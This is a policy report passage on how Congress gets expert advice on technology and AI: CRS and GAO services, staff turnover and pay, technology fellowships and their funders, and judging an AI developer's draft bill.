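The House's 2020 request for rapid fact sheets came from Recommendation 25. CRS already published two-page briefs, so the House stood to gain mainly in speed.

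Recommendation 134, from December 2021, was broader, asking CRS to adapt its work to Congress's changing needs and to collect feedback from users continuously. A hearing that October had brought out many complaints about customer service, and members and staff had few ways to give CRS feedback. Ideas raised at the hearing included shorter reports, podcasts, a better website and material suited to what staff already know. Others would help analysts keep up with their fields by letting them attend academic conferences or work temporarily for a committee. For a fast-moving subject like AI, keeping analysts up to date could matter more than changing the format of their reports.

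CRS also has trouble getting information from the executive branch, whereas GAO has a legal right to agency records. The committee reported that agencies sometimes told CRS analysts to file a Freedom of Information Act request, as any member of the public can, or to get a committee chair's signature first. A CRS analyst who wanted to know how an agency was using AI might have to wait, or rely on what the agency had already published. The committee asked CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office to report such obstacles so that Congress could consider removing them.

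Faster service would not satisfy every member. Several members and staff told the Academy that they wanted an expert to say "you need to do this". But Peha thought members often wanted only their options laid out, which is closer to what CRS does. For example, CRS will compare ways of regulating a technology company by their legal basis, political support and likely effects, but it does not make value judgments.

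### Help with AI policy

AI has become one of STAA's main subjects. In April 2026 GAO listed 44 technology assessments it had finished or begun since 2019, and eight had AI in the title. Some cover uses of AI such as drug development, medical diagnosis and cybersecurity. Three are about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They examine how developers build and train the models, how companies bring them to market, and how the models affect people and the environment.

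One of the eight covered the use of AI to forecast storms, floods and wildfires. GAO reported that machine learning was making forecasts faster and better, but that missing data, for instance from rural areas, could make them less accurate. One of its five policy options was to close these data gaps. In a 2024 Spotlight on deepfakes, which are fake or altered videos, images and recordings made with AI, GAO warned that detection tools had limited success in real-world use and that a deepfake can keep spreading even after someone has identified it. The finding about detection tools is likely to become outdated sooner, because both deepfakes and the tools for detecting them change quickly.

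In 2021, GAO also published a framework for judging whether an organization uses AI responsibly. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring.

GAO gives much of its advice on AI in consultations rather than reports, and it counted more than 67 of these consultations in 2023 and 2024. For six months before one committee met to amend and vote on several AI bills, GAO's experts advised the committee's staff, sometimes answering questions within a day. This kind of help would suit a member deciding whether to require safety tests for AI models, who may need to know within days whether a clause makes technical sense.

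On February 18, 2026, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) made a much broader request, asking GAO to examine the federal and state laws and regulations that govern AI. The review was to include laws written for AI and older ones that could apply to it, such as a general rule that also covers decisions made by software, but the committee set no deadline. The request came in a letter from the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and Jay Obernolte, who chairs its research and technology subcommittee and later cosponsored the bill to create a successor to OTA.

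A bipartisan House task force on AI had called for a similar study in December 2024, partly to help lawmakers understand where federal law already overrides state law. The two chairmen sent their request fourteen months later. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Request GAO Review of Federal and State AI Regulations*, they wanted to give Congress a clear picture of existing rules as it decided what to do next.

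On June 4, less than four months after the letter, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GAO can work fast on a narrow subject. It once produced a report in three months from a single expert roundtable, and it tested the contents of prenatal supplements in under nine months. Surveying AI law across the federal government and 50 states is a far bigger job, so the sponsors probably released their draft before GAO could have finished.

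Members in that position can get some of what they need sooner. CRS lawyers and technology analysts can explain in a confidential memo which state laws a particular clause would override, and GAO's specialists can comment on the technical definitions. Neither would replace the full review, which could show where no federal rule would replace the state laws being overridden. If Congress does not settle the question before January 2027, the review could still help the members who take up the question next.

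## Expert staff and technology fellowships

A CRS lawyer can work out which state laws a clause in a bill would override, but an aide first has to notice the clause and ask about it. The aide then has to judge the answer, explain it to the member and perhaps turn it into an amendment before the committee votes. GAO and CRS can help with parts of this, but their staff do not work for the member and are seldom there when the member decides.

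In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, surveyed senior House and Senate staff. It found that 81 percent considered access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with the access they had. The survey covered expertise of all kinds and came before GAO formed its technology team, so satisfaction with technology advice may have risen since. The results also don't show whether the advice was poor or the offices had too few people to use it.

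Technology companies readily offer help to congressional offices that lack their own experts. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ roughly 360 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Many of these lobbyists know their subject well, but an aide with no technical background will struggle to tell which of their claims to doubt.

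### Turnover and pay

The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress reported in 2022 that most jobs in a House member's office turn over about every two years. Many departing aides move to another congressional office, but the typical aide leaves Congress after four or five years. At that rate, many of the aides who started when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are leaving about now.

House staff turnover in 2021 was the highest in at least 20 years. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, found that 55 percent more aides left their jobs than in 2020. The pandemic and the attack on the Capitol that January made it an unusual year, but the committee had been hearing since 2019 about low pay, long hours and poor prospects for promotion.

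Entry-level staff assistants earned a median of $38,730 in 2020, 30 percent less than the average starting salary for that year's college graduates. The maximum salary matters more to experienced engineers and scientists. In 2021 Speaker Pelosi adopted a Select Committee proposal to separate staff pay from members' salaries of $174,000, and by 2022 a senior aide could earn up to $203,700. After inflation, that maximum was still about 11 percent lower than in 2001.

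Few offices could pay many people that much anyway. Congress raised members' office budgets by 21 percent in fiscal 2022. The next year, the Committee on House Administration revised the budget formula for the first time since 1995 to keep budgets in line with prices and pay. But each member decides how to spend the money, and much of it goes to answering constituents. When requests for help surged early in the pandemic, many offices moved policy aides onto that work.

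A House member may employ up to 22 people, but the average office had 16.75 in 2025, according to the Committee on House Administration, and fewer than ten offices had 21 or more. Most offices could therefore hire a technology specialist without exceeding the limit, but they would have to find money for the salary or replace an aide who does other work.

The House also helps staff repay student loans, up to $10,000 a year and $80,000 in total, if they agree to stay for a year. Congress has since allowed the program to cover courses and professional certificates. The Select Committee wanted the House to stop counting loan repayments toward the pay limit, which would help offices keep their most senior experts. These benefits could persuade some staff to stay a little longer, but the benefits are small compared with what an AI specialist could earn by moving to industry.

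### What the committee recommended

Four of the Select Committee's recommendations directly concern expert staff and fellows. None mentions AI, which was "barely on the House's radar" during the committee's four years, according to the Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation's *Modernization & Innovation*.

| Number | What it asked for | Who had to act | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
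| **74** | Committee staff approved by both the chair and the senior minority member | Party leaders on each committee | Partially implemented (Levin Center, 2024) |
| **84** | More policy staff, especially for committees, support agencies and a restored OTA | Mainly appropriators in both chambers | Partially implemented (Levin Center, 2024) |
| **110** | An office or coordinator to help with interns and fellows | The House, through its Chief Administrative Officer | Closed as implemented (2025) |
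| **111** | The same resources for fellows and detailees (staff lent by agencies) as for professional staff | Mainly the Committee on House Administration | Partially implemented (Levin Center, 2024) |

The Levin Center is a university center, so its labels are unofficial. Recommendations 74, 84 and 111 are not on the House's mid-2026 list of those closed since January 2025. They may still be open, or the House may have closed them before 2025.

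Recommendation 84 would add the most experts, but it depends on Congress funding it every year. Growth at GAO and CRS can count toward it even if no committee hires a technologist.

Recommendation 74 could help committees keep expertise longer. Because committee aides usually work for one party, many lose their jobs when control of the House changes. An AI specialist whom both parties had approved would have a better chance of staying. Both parties could also start from the same account of what a technology can do, and argue about what to do with it. But each party would have to give up part of its budget for someone it did not fully control, and either could block a candidate. They should find it easier to agree on a computer scientist than on a lawyer who runs investigations.

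The other two recommendations concern how the House treats people who already work there. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 117-136* records the committee's findings that the quality of fellowships varied from office to office and that fellows and detailees needed computers and secure devices. House rules let fellows use only equipment that an office had already bought and another aide had used. The committee wanted fellows to have secure, up-to-date devices, but only under a formal agreement. When it proposed this change in July 2021, it specified phones and laptops (Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, 2021).

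In response to recommendation 110, the House set up an Intern Resource Office, which hired a director in early 2024. The office helps House offices train interns and plan internship programs, but it does much less for fellows. The Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) explains that fellows are usually further along in their careers and arrange their training with their host offices. This is reasonable for technical knowledge, but a scientist with 15 years of experience may know no more than an intern about how a bill gets through committee, and still has to learn it from the host office or the fellowship program.

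### How technology fellowships work

An outside organization usually pays the fellow, so a congressional office gets an expert without using its salary budget. The fellowship program finds candidates, and the office decides whom to accept and what work to assign.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent its first fellows to Congress in 1973. Applicants generally need a doctorate, though engineers can qualify with a master's degree and three years of work experience. Other scientific and engineering societies choose and pay most of the congressional fellows, while AAAS trains them and helps them find congressional offices to work in. About 30 fellows go to Congress each year, each for one year.

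Travis Moore, a former House aide, started TechCongress, which placed its first fellows in 2016. It looks for people with practical experience of technology, such as software engineers and security researchers, and does not require a doctorate. Foundations provide much of its money. The fellows it selects interview with congressional offices and then work there for about a year.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service began placing fellows in 2022. It specializes in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, and also sends fellows to federal agencies and think tanks. Its early fellowships could last up to two years and were funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

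A short fellowship can lead to a long career in Congress. Chris Soghoian, a computer security researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office as a TechCongress fellow and stayed as an adviser. Rush Holt, a physicist who held a congressional fellowship in the early 1980s, later served 16 years in the House and repeatedly tried to restore OTA's funding. These two cases do not establish how often this happens.

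Fellows' achievements during their fellowships are also hard to measure. A fellow may write the first draft of a bill that passes, but the member might have introduced a similar one anyway. Offices that ask for a technology fellow are probably already more interested in technology than others, so comparing them with offices that have no fellow would exaggerate the fellows' effect. The best argument for fellowships is that they give an office with no technical staff someone who can read a research paper, question a company's engineers and notice when a legal definition makes no technical sense.

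A new fellow may need several months of a one-year fellowship to learn how Congress works, and then has to leave just as that knowledge becomes useful. Unless the office can afford to hire the fellow, it has to start again with someone new.

### The dispute over who pays

Some of the organizations that pay fellows' salaries have strong views about AI or sell it. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described Horizon fellows working for members and committees that were shaping AI policy. Horizon's backer, Open Philanthropy, was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics worried that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and toward rules that might favor the largest developers.

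That December, Politico reported on six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The fellows' hosts included Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. These donors had a more direct interest, since Congress was considering rules for their products.

Horizon replied that its fellowship did not promote particular policies, select applicants for their views on long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. AAAS said it ran its program independently of the companies. Such separation makes direct instructions from a donor less likely, but it does less to prevent subtler influence, because a fellow may hope to work for a donor later or may come from a professional circle where most people share the donor's concerns. Politico's reporting established who paid for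 the fellowships and where the fellows worked, which is good evidence of a possible conflict of interest but much weaker evidence that a donor changed a bill.

The House has since tightened its rules. Appropriators asked for a report from the Sergeant at Arms, the House's chief security official, who warned that "the lack of knowledge about who funds fellowships could create a significant vulnerability." People who wanted to infiltrate Congress could offer an office a free fellow, and the office had no real way to check what that fellow was doing.

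The Committee on House Administration's chair and senior Democrat approved new rules in November 2025, and they took effect on January 3, 2026. At least two days before a fellow starts, an office must now file a signed agreement certifying that it will follow a set of House rules. Without the agreement, the fellow gets no House badge or network account. Fellows can serve for no more than 12 months in a five-year period, and their badges expire when the term ends.

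The agreement resembles the one the Select Committee wanted in return for giving fellows better equipment. The rules make it easier for the House to know who its fellows are and to cut off their access on time. But the subcommittee's summary includes no requirement to name a program's donors, the gap the Sergeant at Arms had pointed out. The rules also do not cover the Senate, where the six AAAS fellows worked.

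The 12-month limit reduces the time an outside group's fellow can spend in the House, but it also forces experienced fellows to leave. A two-year program would have to move its fellows to the Senate or an agency for the second year unless a House office hired them.

Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows work that would benefit the sponsoring organization, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge. This rule is easy to apply when a company sends its own employee, but harder when several companies fund a scientific society that pays the fellow. A public list of each program's donors would let members, reporters and other staff see where a conflict might arise, and an office could then keep a fellow off certain bills.

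Congress could also pay for the fellows itself. Thirty fellows at $100,000 each would cost $3 million a year before benefits, less than the $4 million that the House's modernization account received for 2026. Public funding would remove the donors' influence but not every conflict of interest, since some fellows would still come from AI companies and expect to return to them. The program would also be vulnerable to cuts in the yearly budget, like those that ended OTA.

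### Judging a draft bill on AI

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Many kinds of organizations offer lawmakers draft bills, and an AI developer knows things about its technology that Congress needs to know. But the developer also has a stake in the rules, so congressional staff need to be able to judge such a draft for themselves.

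The Next Web reported that under the draft bill, people who evaluate AI models would not need a license. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

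CRS and GAO could answer some of an aide's questions about the draft, but evaluating the court standard takes more judgment. If tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that anyone is about to use it, the government might not be able to prove that the risk is imminent. A technically trained aide would be more likely to notice that problem and could suggest different wording, or explain to the member why a high standard might be worth keeping to prevent arbitrary bans.

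If the aide were a fellow, the member would also need to know who was paying the aide. Moskovitz, whose money helped start the Horizon fellowships, was an early investor in Anthropic. The member should know about that investment before relying on a Horizon fellow's advice about the company's bill, though it would not make the fellow's analysis wrong.
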